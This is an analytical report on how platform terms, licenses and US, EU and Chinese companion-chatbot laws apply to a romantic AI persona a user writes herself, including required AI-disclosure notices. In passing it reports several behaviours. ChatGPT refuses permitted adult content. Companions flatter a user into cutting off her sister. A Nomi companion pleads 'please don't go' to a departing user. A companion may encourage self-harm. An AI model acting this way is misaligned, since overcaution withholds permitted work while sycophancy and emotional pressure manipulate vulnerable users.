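In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. Fortune (2025) reported that he described this as a way to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI then delayed the feature twice. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority reported that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Six months later, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the project still had no launch date, and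 ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

An adult who wants a sexual relationship with Daniel therefore faces a limit that isn't in the list of prohibited uses. One user complained about this on OpenAI's forum in a post titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. The post is an anecdote, and it relies partly on ChatGPT's statement that explicit content would never be allowed, which is weak evidence because a model doesn't know its maker's plans. But it correctly distinguishes a ban from a refusal. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced a policy wrongly. If Daniel starts giving evasive replies halfway through a love scene, the user hasn't lost her account or received a notice, so it isn't clear what she would appeal.

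The model can also be less strict than the company's rules. In August 2026, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would not use romantic language with users it identifies as under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Less than two months later, Common Sense Media tested the teen version and found that its guardrails weren't working as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Regulators can therefore learn more from testing what a model does with a persona than from reading the policy.

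Other general assistants have different rules on sexual content. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibited erotic chats with Claude, and Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 banned content made for sexual gratification. xAI, by contrast, gave its chatbot Grok sexually explicit companions, the best known of which is a ready-made character called Ani. A user who moves Daniel from ChatGPT because she misses his old manner may therefore face stricter terms on Claude or looser ones on Grok.

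### What companion services take from the user

*The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of service and privacy policies of six romantic AI platforms, chosen mainly for their popularity. Three are Western (Grok's Ani, Nomi and Replika) and three are Chinese (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). Two researchers coded every document independently, and the rest of the team checked passages and helped settle unclear cases. The team didn't calculate how often the two coders agreed.

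All three Western services let users keep the copyright in what they write, but the companies take broad rights to use it. Replika's terms of February 2023 require a "perpetual, irrevocable, and sublicensable" license. Grok's terms of November 2025 let xAI share user content for "any purpose", which Zhan and colleagues found contradicts xAI's privacy policy. Nomi's terms also cover using that content in a sale of the service. If the woman wrote Daniel on one of these platforms, she would own her description of him, but she could not stop the company from using it.

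The companies also want to use the conversations for training. Only Grok, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao offered any way to refuse, and Zhumengdao required users to write to the company. Zhan and colleagues argue that a perpetual license defeats the purpose of an opt-out. That is slightly overstated, because a court or regulator could hold a company to its promise not to train on someone's chats, whatever the license allows. Their argument is stronger for chats that a company has already used for training, because a later opt-out can't remove them from the model.

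The study's best point is that people accept the terms when they register, before they are attached to a companion, and that attachment then leads them to disclose more. This applies even more strongly to general assistants, of which the study covered only Grok. Someone who signed up to ChatGPT for help with job applications agreed to its terms as a user of office software, and nobody asked her to agree again when she began telling her companion Daniel about her marriage.

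Companies can also change their terms with little notice. For most of the world, xAI only has to update the date at the top of Grok's terms. Several of the six platforms treat continued use as consent, while Xingye and Zhumengdao promise to tell users about major changes, usually with a message or banner in the app. Only xAI kept earlier terms online for comparison. OpenAI gave more warning for its latest policy, which it dated October 21, 2026 and put into effect 30 days later.

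Zhan and colleagues show that these companies' contracts give intimate conversations no special protection. They read only documents and didn't check what the companies do with the data. Because they didn't compare romantic platforms with other AI services, their study doesn't show that these companies treat users worse than the rest of the industry does. They acknowledge that ordinary chatbots and smart-home products have similar clauses.

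### Making users responsible for their own safety

Rauh and colleagues found manipulative design in all five companion apps they audited, and they also read the apps' terms. Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi all had clauses implying that users alone are responsible for how the service works, including what the model writes and their own safety. All but Replika also let the company change its terms immediately and without notice.

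One way companies shift this responsibility is by listing prohibited uses. A company typically forbids customers to use the service for self-harm content, rather than promising that its companion will not encourage self-harm. OpenAI's policy, for example, says users "cannot use our services for" promoting or facilitating suicide. If a companion encourages a desperate user to hurt herself, she may have broken a rule in the contract, while the company has made no matching promise. These lists have a legitimate purpose, since some people do try to extract dangerous material. But they treat every harmful reply as something the user did with a tool, which poorly describes a conversation in which the model raised the subject.

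This finding is consistent with that of Zhan and colleagues, who count only four of their six platforms, not including Replika and Nomi, as limiting responsibility for the AI's reliability. They looked for a different kind of clause, one warning that the AI makes mistakes. Maoxiang, for instance, calls its output "for reference only" and makes users bear the consequences of relying on it, while Zhumengdao tells them to check numbers, times and facts. Such warnings suit a search tool but are of little use to someone whose companion has told her, accurately or not, that her friends don't appreciate her.

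On platforms where users publish characters, the operator can also hold those users responsible. Zhan and colleagues found strict liability clauses for users alongside Xingye's content license. Yet operators also encourage publishing. Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot all have marketplaces of user-made characters and reward creators with in-app currency for making more characters and more popular ones. It is hard to see an operator as a neutral host when it rewards users for whatever attracts the most chats.

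Rauh and colleagues believe that terms like these conflict with EU consumer law, and they want lawmakers to add AI services to the EU's list of unfair terms. A clause that assigns responsibility to the user doesn't settle who is liable in court, and New York voids some such clauses.

### How the apps steer users who are "solely responsible"

The design of the apps makes these clauses harder to defend. Rauh and colleagues started with more than 130 apps and picked the five with the most users among those that simulate relationships and allow heavy customization. In November 2025, one researcher signed up to each app, explored the free features, then paid, subscribed and cancelled. The researcher returned after 4 and 25 hours to see what the app had sent. Two people independently annotated the recordings of each app for the second and third stages.

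The researchers recorded 276 dark patterns. In 87 cases the app hid, delayed or obscured information, in 100 it skewed or restricted the user's choices, and the other 89 fell outside those categories. A typical skewed choice was a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. Replika had the most in the first two categories, with 50, followed by Nomi with 37. Paradot displayed a notice that it was creating memories, and when the researcher clicked to see them, a prompt for a paid upgrade appeared. Someone who has spent weeks telling a companion about her life might find it hard to decline the upgrade.

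The totals are only a rough guide. Annotators can find more in an app with more screens, and a small close button counts as much as a false statement. The two annotators also disagreed on 23 of the 276 cases, often about whether something was ordinary marketing or manipulation. But the designs clearly exist, and an operator that tries this hard to influence its customers' decisions has a weak case for holding them solely responsible for the results.

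### Licenses for open models

A user who runs Daniel on her own computer has no service contract for the model, only a license. The Apache License 2.0, for example, covers GPT-J, the model that Chai adapted for its early companion Eliza. It lists no forbidden uses, so it permits any romance or erotica that is legal. The developer supplies the model "as is", without any warranty, and disclaims liability for damage. The developer also gives the user a perpetual and irrevocable copyright license, in nearly the same words as the license that Replika's users give the company.

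Meta attached more conditions to Llama 3.1, the model in Kirk and colleagues' experiment on warmth. Its July 2024 license incorporates a list of prohibited uses, including sexual exploitation of children, promotion of suicide and passing off the model's output as human. Erotic roleplay for adults isn't on the list. Users own the modifications they make and alone decide whether the model is suitable for their purpose. Meta can end the license of anyone who breaks the rules, but it would rarely find out about a breach on a private computer.

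Holding the user responsible is easier to justify here, because she controls almost everything except the temperament the developer trained into the model.

| | ChatGPT (policy of November 2026) | Grok (terms of November 2025) | Nomi (terms in use in late 2025) | Llama 3.1 (license of July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual roleplay for adults | Not banned, but the model restricts it | xAI warns of "sexual situations" | Adults only; company may remove "objectionable" content | Not banned |
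| Rights in what the user writes | User keeps them (terms of December 2024) | User keeps copyright; xAI may share for "any purpose" | User keeps copyright; company may use it in a sale | User owns her modifications |
| Responsibility for replies | User accountable for misuse; liability capped (terms of December 2024) | xAI disclaims errors | User | User |
| Changes | Latest policy dated 30 days before it took effect | New date on the document is enough | Immediate, without notice | Developer can't alter a downloaded copy |

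### Daniel on ChatGPT and on Nomi

Suppose the woman sets Daniel up on two services. She pastes his description into ChatGPT's custom instructions and enters it in Nomi's free-text boxes for a companion's traits and background. Neither company's rules prohibit this, and both services have room for the detail about the boatyard.

The services first differ when she wants a sexual scene. OpenAI's policy permits it, but the model is likely to refuse or steer away. Nomi admits only adults and reserves the right to remove "objectionable" content, so the company decides where the limit is. Rauh and colleagues noted two instances of erotic or objectifying content on Nomi, compared with 24 on Linky. But they weren't trying to provoke any, so these counts are weak evidence of what Nomi's model would write for someone who asked.

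Then she tells each Daniel about another quarrel with her sister, and each agrees that she should cut her sister off. She wrote that he never lectures, which may partly explain why they agree, but the developers may have contributed as much by training their models to please. Neither company's terms distinguish between these causes. Nomi's terms make her responsible for the output in either case, and OpenAI's limit what she could recover.

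When Rauh and colleagues' tester told a Nomi companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and added that it would miss them deeply. The tester had given the character only the minimum or default settings, so the plea came from the company's instructions or the model rather than from anything a user had written into the character. Nomi's terms would still hold the user responsible for it.

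## Which laws cover a persona that the user wrote?

US chatbot laws place duties on whoever supplies the chatbot, even where the company's terms make the user responsible. They regulate the system that produces the replies, so a user who writes a persona into ChatGPT's settings doesn't take on an operator's duties or relieve OpenAI of them. States differ on which systems they cover. The law is least certain about people who publish personas for strangers and people who run a model at home and let others use it.

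### Capability, relationship features or conversation

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do. The definition covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which includes "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It does not depend on how the system is marketed or whether anyone has written a persona yet.

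New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by keeping data from earlier conversations, asking unsolicited questions about emotions and carrying on a personal dialogue. This summary comes from the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing a later bill. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the definition in California's law as slightly broader because it doesn't mention stored history or unsolicited prompts.

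What the user writes could affect whether ChatGPT counts as an AI companion under Article 47. In Daniel's description, the user wrote "You remember what I tell you and ask about it later", which was a request for at least one of the listed features and probably two. If ChatGPT then asks unprompted how she feels about her sister, she could argue that it is an AI companion. OpenAI could reply that it designed an assistant and she designed the companion. The word "designed" doesn't settle whose design counts. Her case would be stronger if ChatGPT also asked such questions of people who had written no persona.

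Other states regulate conversational AI whether or not it involves a relationship. The lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson place Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in this group in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarizes that state's act as covering publicly accessible AI that "primarily simulates human conversation". The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* has nearly the same wording, and the Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* covers services whose "primary purpose" is simulating conversation.

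Tobey and colleagues call this language broader than California's, but it may be narrower for a general assistant. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT primarily answers questions and completes tasks, and that conversation is only the means. I doubt many judges would accept this argument about a product that consists of exchanging messages, but California's definition rules it out.

A legal test based on a system's intended purpose would favor general assistants most. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) gives the proposed federal GUARD Act as an example, since it would cover systems designed or marketed to simulate companionship. The same user-written persona could then be covered on Nomi but not on ChatGPT.

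### What is in force and what starts in 2027

Twelve states have companion chatbot laws, but as of early December 2026 only New York, California and Hawaii have one in force. Tobey and colleagues listed the other nine states' laws as taking effect in 2027. Since they wrote, New York and California have each enacted a second law. Eichen and Leong (2026) reported in *Adam's Law* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on September 10. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on October 28.

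*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) uses a wider category that also includes laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Utah's law concerns mental health chatbots, while Maine's and New Hampshire's are more general. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) gives the starting dates for those two.

| Start | Law | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2025 | Maine LD 1727 | Chatbots that consumers could mistake for a person |
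| November 5, 2025 | New York Article 47 (S-3008C) | Relationship features |
| January 1, 2026 | California SB 243 | Capability |
| January 1, 2026 | New Hampshire HB 143 | Chatbots that knowingly encourage harmful conduct by children |
| In force by September 1, 2026 | Hawaii SB 3001 | Relationship features |
| January 1, 2027 | Colorado HB26-1263 | Conversation |
| January 1, 2027 | New York S9051B | Conversation, without "primarily" |
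| January 1, 2027, with most duties from July 1 | California SB 1119 | Capability, as in SB 243 |
| July 1, 2027 | Idaho SB 1297, Iowa SF 2417 | Conversation |
| During 2027 | Connecticut SB 5, Nebraska LB 525 | Conversation |
| During 2027 | Georgia SB 540, Oregon SB 1546, Rhode Island SB 2195, Washington HB 2225 | Relationship features |

### Why ChatGPT is probably a companion chatbot in California

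SB 243 puts its duties on an operator, "a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user" in California. A companion chatbot platform is one "that allows a user to engage with companion chatbots". These definitions are nearly circular, but they identify the party that gives users access. A company that runs a companion app on a rented model is an operator even if it didn't train the model. The firm that rents out the model doesn't obviously make a platform available to the app's users.

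California exempts three kinds of product. The first is a bot used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. The second is a video game character that talks only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or sex. The third is a stand-alone voice assistant that doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to stir emotions. The exemptions therefore don't cover a dating game character who will talk about anything, or a smart speaker that plays a romantic partner and remembers earlier conversations.

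ChatGPT doesn't fit any of these exemptions. Many people use it for work, but the productivity exemption includes the word "only", and OpenAI has studied how people use ChatGPT for emotional support. ChatGPT adapts its replies, can play a lover, and carries instructions and memories from one chat to the next. Eichen and Leong, who write for the law firm ZwillGen, conclude that the definition can cover a system that wasn't built for companionship if it can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user prompts it to. They expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

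On this reading, the law covers ChatGPT because of what the product can do, not because a user wrote Daniel. The user's sister is also using a companion chatbot, even if she uses ChatGPT only for invoices, because the product has the same capabilities in her account. OpenAI therefore can't avoid the law by pointing out that a user wrote the romantic part.

OpenAI's best counterargument is that California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" to provide emotional support and simulate relationships. Because SB 1119 borrows SB 243's definition, a company could cite this description as evidence of what legislators had in mind. But neither law contains a marketing test, and California State Senate's press release on the bill's passage, *A Victory for Children*, refers more broadly to protections for "children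 interacting with chatbots".

A court could still read the definition more narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum warned in 2025 that companies might struggle to tell whether repeated conversations amount to a "sustained" relationship, particularly with general-purpose products. Anyone injured by a covered company's violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

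### New York's wider definition and the case against it

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) has the broadest definition of the laws discussed here. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This includes the companions in Article 47, but it can also include chatbots that never engage in romantic conversation. Press reports such as LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* describe a ban on certain companion chatbots for children, which makes the law sound narrower than it is.

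New York exempts chatbots that a business uses internally. It also exempts those that operators offer solely for customer service, efficiency, research or technical help, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. A coding assistant that can also discuss divorce does not qualify for the second exemption, even if its users only ask about code. California's corresponding exemption depends instead on what people use the chatbot for.

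Business groups objected to this breadth before the bill passed. In a May 9 memo described in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Business Council called the definition overly broad. It said the bill would cover homework tutors, language-learning apps, coding tools and shopping assistants, even though they pose none of the dangers of companions. It also objected to the lack of an exemption for education.

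The memo criticized an earlier draft. Legislators later removed a ban on first-person pronouns and a right for individuals to sue, both of which the Council had objected to. They replaced the term "advanced chatbot" but kept its definition, and they did not add an exemption for education. California's SB 1119, by contrast, exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use.

Supporters reply that the law restricts features rather than whole products. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes a ban on providing unsafe features to minors, such as simulated companionship. The New York State Senate's announcement of the bill also emphasized the ways chatbots create emotional connections with minors. On this reading, a tutoring chatbot could fall under the definition and still teach, provided it didn't pose as a friend. The Tech Oversight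 Project (2026), a campaign group, adds that more than 20 organizations and over 300 mental health practitioners endorsed the bill, though these endorsements don't address the objection to its wording.

The reply works for a tutor that discusses only fractions. It works less well for one that tells a pupil "I think you did a great job", the Council's own example, because the enacted list of unsafe features still includes personal opinions and flattery. An education exemption would have met this concern with little downside. A definition based on marketing would also have satisfied many critics, but with a much larger downside, because it would have excluded the general assistants that surveys suggest most people who turn to AI for company use.

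For Daniel's author, who is an adult, S9051B means in practice that the operator must check her age before letting Daniel behave like a human partner.

### Could a character author be an operator?

Writing Daniel for her own use doesn't make her an operator under any of these definitions, since each requires supplying something to a user or the public. Whether she is an operator is less clear if she publishes him on a platform and strangers talk to him.

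Under SB 243, the user who wrote Daniel has a good argument that the company is the operator, because the company makes the platform available and she only adds to it. SB 1119 is less clear. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot available and omits the word "platform". The answer then depends on whether Daniel is a chatbot or only text that a chatbot reads. SB 243 lends some support to the first view, since it refers to "a companion chatbot on its companion chatbot platform", as though each character were a separate bot.

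The second view, that the user is not an operator, is more convincing. A companion chatbot has to be an AI system, and the user supplied only four sentences of text. SB 1119 also requires operators either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must assess risks before release, offer parental controls and limit session length by default. A hobbyist on someone else's platform can do almost none of this, and courts tend to avoid readings that impose impossible duties.

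New York's S9051B poses the greatest risk to her. It defines an operator as any person who "provides a covered AI companion to a user", and a person can be an individual. The law prohibits "design features" that, among other things, generate output suggesting that the chatbot is a human character. She wrote Daniel as a 41-year-old boatbuilder from Galway, so a lawyer could argue that she supplied the feature the law restricts.

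The author would have two good arguments that she is not an operator. New York's definition of a person ends with "any other form of business enterprise", which suggests that legislators had in mind individuals who run a business. An operator is also expected to check users' ages, and only the platform can do that. The state attorney general, who enforces the law and can make rules under it, could settle the question with a short rule. Until then, a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation might deter a cautious author. The platform can't use its terms to pass its own liability on to her, because New York voids clauses that shift liability to someone in exchange for access.

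Colorado's legislators expanded the definition of an operator to include individuals. An earlier version of the Colorado General Assembly's bill limited it to a "partnership, corporation, or entity". A Senate committee amendment added "person", and the final act kept the word. The legislators may have wanted to cover sole traders. Under the act, an operator either develops a service and makes it publicly available or offers one to a consumer. Someone could do the second without having built anything, but it is a stretch to call one character on another company's platform a service.

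Iowa's law is safer for people who write personas, because it defines an operator as someone who both develops the service and makes it available. Idaho's definition expressly includes natural persons, but the service must be a software application, web interface or computer program, and a character description is none of these.

Her position would change if she built a small website, paid a developer for access to its model and let strangers chat with Daniel there. She would then be supplying the whole system, and both California's and New York's definitions would fit her. SB 243 has no exemption for small operators. SB 1119 exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but only from its audits and only until 2032.

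### The firm that trained the model

When a company builds its app on another company's model, the model's developer is often harder to hold liable than the app company. Iowa's legislators provided that a developer isn't liable solely because a third party used its model to create a conversational service. KIVI-TV reported a similar protection in Idaho's bill, which a Google representative supported at a hearing.

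Colorado may go further. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed that making a service publicly available should include supplying it to a third party "through sale, licensing, or other means". A firm that builds a complete chatbot and licenses it to a companion brand could then be an operator along with the brand. A firm that rents out only a model could still argue that it doesn't offer a conversational service. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the department scheduled the hearing on these proposals to begin on October 26.

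In New York, the Business Council feared that the term "responsible party" would cover model developers and cloud companies. The enacted S9051B defines the term as an operator or an individual who controls an operator's compliance, but never uses it in the sections on prohibition and enforcement, so the definition seems to have no effect.

### A model on her own computer

If the user runs her persona, Daniel, on her own laptop, these laws probably impose no duties on her and give her no protection. It makes little sense to say that she makes a chatbot available to herself, and Colorado, Idaho and Iowa cover only services open to the public. No operator would have to give her a notice or refer her to a crisis line.

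The laws may still apply to whoever supplied the software. Publishing model weights alone doesn't seem to count as providing a companion chatbot, because the weights have no interface. A program that downloads a model and opens a chat window comes closer to California's "platform" and New York's "covered AI companion". Some of these programs may be exempt in Idaho, which excludes software that is primarily for developers or researchers and marketed to them, and in Iowa, which excludes products for research and development. Neither exclusion would help a company that sold a private AI girlfriend to run on the buyer's phone. The company would need a crisis protocol but would never see the conversations, so it would have to build the protocol into the program.

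She could also take on duties by sharing Daniel, for example by running him on a home server and giving a friend a login. The laws limited to publicly accessible systems still wouldn't apply, but California's and New York's laws refer only to "a user", which would include a single friend. New York's mention of business enterprises would again help her. An attorney general seems very unlikely to pursue the case unless the friend was a child and something had gone badly wrong.

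### The EU and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A *deployer* is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless they use it in a "personal non-professional activity". The Act's rules on scope repeat this exception, exempting private individuals from deployers' obligations when their use is purely personal.

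A woman who writes Daniel for herself therefore has no duties as a deployer, whether he runs on ChatGPT or on her laptop. If she uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is still a provider and has to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI. If a companion app rents its model, there are two providers, with the developer responsible for the model and the app's company for the finished system. Most of the US state laws divide responsibility less clearly.

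An author who publishes Daniel on a platform is unlikely to be a provider, because he appears inside another company's product and under that company's name. If she earns money from him, her use is no longer purely personal and she could become a deployer. This would change little, because deployers of ordinary chatbots have few duties.

The exception mentions only deployers, but "putting into service" can include supplying a system for one's own use. Read literally, this might make someone who assembles a chatbot at home its provider, although I doubt any regulator would want to bring such a case. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) noted in May that EU negotiators had agreed to amend parts of the Act before most of it was due to apply on August 2, 2026.

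Under draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025, the main duties stay with the company when a user writes the character, as in the US. The draft mainly binds companies whose AI services simulate a human personality, interact emotionally, and are offered to the public in China. It also bars users from generating certain content. It doesn't cover internal and research systems or products available only abroad.

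### Daniel under each law

The table assumes that Daniel's author is an adult living where the law applies. It also assumes that she has published him on the character platform but kept him private in the cases covered by the other columns.

| | Companion app | Character platform | General assistant | Own computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (in force) | Covers it; the company is the operator | Covers it; the platform is the operator and she is not | Probably covers it; the company is the operator | No operator, unless the chat program counts as a platform |
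| New York Article 47 (in force) | Covers it | Probably covers it | Unclear; depends on whose design counts | Probably doesn't apply |
| Colorado, Idaho and Iowa (2027) | Cover it | Cover the platform; she is probably not an operator | Probably cover it, if conversation is its primary function | Don't apply to private use |
| New York S9051B (January 2027) | Covers it | Covers the platform; her own position is unclear | Covers it | Doesn't apply to her own use; unclear if she shares him |
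| California SB 1119 (2027) | Covers it; fewer duties if adults only | Covers the platform; she is probably not an operator | Probably covers it | Probably no operator |
| EU AI Act | The company is a provider | The platform is a provider; she may be a deployer if she earns money | The company is a provider; her use is exempt | Her use is exempt from deployers' duties; the developer answers for the model |

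## What does an AI disclosure tell someone who wrote the character?

An *AI disclosure* is a notice telling users that they are talking to an AI. Tobey and colleagues found that all 12 state companion laws require one in some form. The EU's AI Act also requires one. The woman who wrote Daniel learns almost nothing from it, because she invented his age and his trade. A disclosure can correct the belief that a companion is human, but she doesn't believe that, and her risk of dependence has another source.

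### When operators have to give notice

California's SB 243 requires operators to give adults an AI disclosure only if a reasonable person talking to the chatbot "would be misled" into thinking it was human. Operators must always give the disclosure to users they know are minors. By default, those users also get a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

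New York requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, regardless of what anyone believes. Under Article 47, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is required only once a day. They must repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

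Washington will go further in January 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to give similar repeated notices and take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, even when a user asks. Oregon's law starts the same day and is closer to California's, as Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains.

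| Law | Adults | Minors | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Article 47 | At the start, then every three hours | Same as adults | November 5, 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Always, with a reminder every three hours | January 1, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | By the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Same, in a form children understand | August 2, 2026 |
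| Oregon SB 1546 | Only if a reasonable person would think it human | Always, with a reminder every three hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | At the start, then every three hours | At the start, then every hour | January 1, 2027 |

Reminders every three hours are too infrequent to reach many of the people who become attached. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew sadder at parting after conversations of five to ten minutes a day, so they would never have seen one.

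It can also be unclear when an interaction starts. Washington's legislators didn't define "continued interaction". If the woman messages Daniel every half hour through an eight-hour working day, that could be one long interaction or 16 short ones. A cautious operator might show her the notice 16 times. New York's once-a-day limit avoids this problem.

### Daniel in California and Washington

OpenAI may never have to show adult ChatGPT users the notice in California's SB 243, which is required only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. A reasonable person who had opened ChatGPT, pasted in a character description and started chatting seems unlikely to be misled. The law doesn't specify how much of the user's own knowledge the reasonable person shares, but even someone who hadn't written the character would see ChatGPT's name on the screen.

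Operators must still tell every user that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. OpenAI may therefore have to give a 45-year-old woman this warning without having to tell her that Daniel is an AI.

The answer could change if she published him on another service, even with the same description. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky let people chat both with each other and with AI characters, and didn't clearly distinguish the two kinds of notification. Paradot's character profiles listed a job and a city, much like dating profiles. A stranger who got a message on a service like these from Daniel, 41, a boatbuilder in Galway, could reasonably take him for a real man, and the operator would then owe that stranger a notice.

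Washington's ban on claiming to be human affects the author more directly. If she adds the line "Never admit that you are an AI," an operator in Washington will have to take reasonable measures to override it from January 2027, because the act makes no exception for a user who wrote the claim herself.

The ban is harder to apply to ordinary fiction. It also covers output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice, and Daniel's mentioning that he spent the morning planing a hull arguably does that. Because the act requires only reasonable measures, an operator could probably allow that remark and answer truthfully when she sincerely asks what he is. But sincerity is hard to recognize, since "Are you real?" might be a line in a love scene or a question from someone who has begun to wonder. An operator that fears a lawsuit will tend to break character in both cases.

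### Obvious to whom?

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has an exception that looks similar to California's condition. Providers must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the context.

This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the EU's late amendments to the Act delayed only one part of Article 50, the machine-readable marking of AI output. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply with that part.

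Daniel's author knows that Daniel is an AI, but that doesn't make it "obvious" enough to exempt the provider from disclosing it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers first identify everyone likely to use the system, including people they didn't aim it at. They then ask whether an average member of that audience would have "almost no doubt" that they were dealing with an AI. Providers can't rely on the exception if the system is open to children, elderly people or others who may find it harder to tell. A coding assistant open only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game if its nature is obvious to every player. ChatGPT is open to almost anyone, so OpenAI must tell all ChatGPT users that they are talking to an AI, including those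 who wrote the character.

The same conversation can therefore require a notice in Dublin but not in Los Angeles. OpenAI could point out that Article 50 takes account of "the context of use", and argue that a user's own custom instructions make that context unusually clear. But the duty concerns how a provider designs a system for all its users, which better supports the Commission's reading. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The European Commission (2026) approved the text of the guidelines in July and planned to adopt it formally once translations were ready.

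The Commission also says that a sentence in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a vague label such as "assistant" or a statement that the service "uses LLMs". The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are probably necessary where people may form emotional attachments, such as with AI companions. The need for reminders seems to depend on how people use a system, so it could extend to a general assistant that users have turned into a partner. To remind only those users, OpenAI would have to identify them, perhaps by scanning custom instructions for descriptions of a romantic partner, which many users would find more intrusive than a reminder.

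When a user runs a model on her own computer, whether Article 50 requires a disclosure depends on what she downloads. The duty applies to open-source developers who offer a complete chatbot, even a free one, but not to those who release only a model's weights. Her chat program may therefore open with a notice, which she can delete if she can edit the code.

### Knowing that he is an AI and missing him anyway

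Mistaking a companion for a human is only one possible cause of attachment, and an unlikely one for people who build their own. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies to chatbots a well-known account of intimacy, in which closeness grows when one person reveals something about themselves and the other's response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. If this account is right, a banner above the chat saying that Daniel is software changes little, because the woman can still tell him about her sister and feel understood when he asks a good question about it.

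Interviews with users are consistent with this. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), most of the Replika users described emotional connections at least as strong as those with people. Some ChatGPT users knew it was an AI but treated it as a person anyway, and one said they did this automatically. However, the Replika users were persistently ambivalent about what their companion was. A person can know that Daniel isn't human and still be unsure whether anything in him cares about her.

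The standard notice, "You are not communicating with a human," doesn't address that uncertainty, because she can accept it and still believe that Daniel is a conscious AI who loves her. This belief may matter more than the belief that he is human, which legislators had in mind, because a month of using a warm model made participants in Kirk and colleagues' study somewhat more inclined to think AI is conscious.

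The New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), an earlier bill for the same article, would have required operators to state in large bold capitals that the companion was a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law requires them to say only that the user isn't communicating with a human. The earlier wording would at least have told Daniel's author something she might dispute. But it would also have committed the state to a position on machine feelings, and a determined believer could have replied that Daniel's emotions are real but not human.

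### Whether reminders help or hurt

The main published criticism of reminders is an opinion paper, not an experiment. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo published it in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think it is a mistake to assume that mandatory reminders will greatly reduce risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. They also warn that reminders could worsen distress in people who are already isolated. For example, if a woman's only conversation of the day is with Daniel, the reminders might tell her every three hours that she has spent the day alone.

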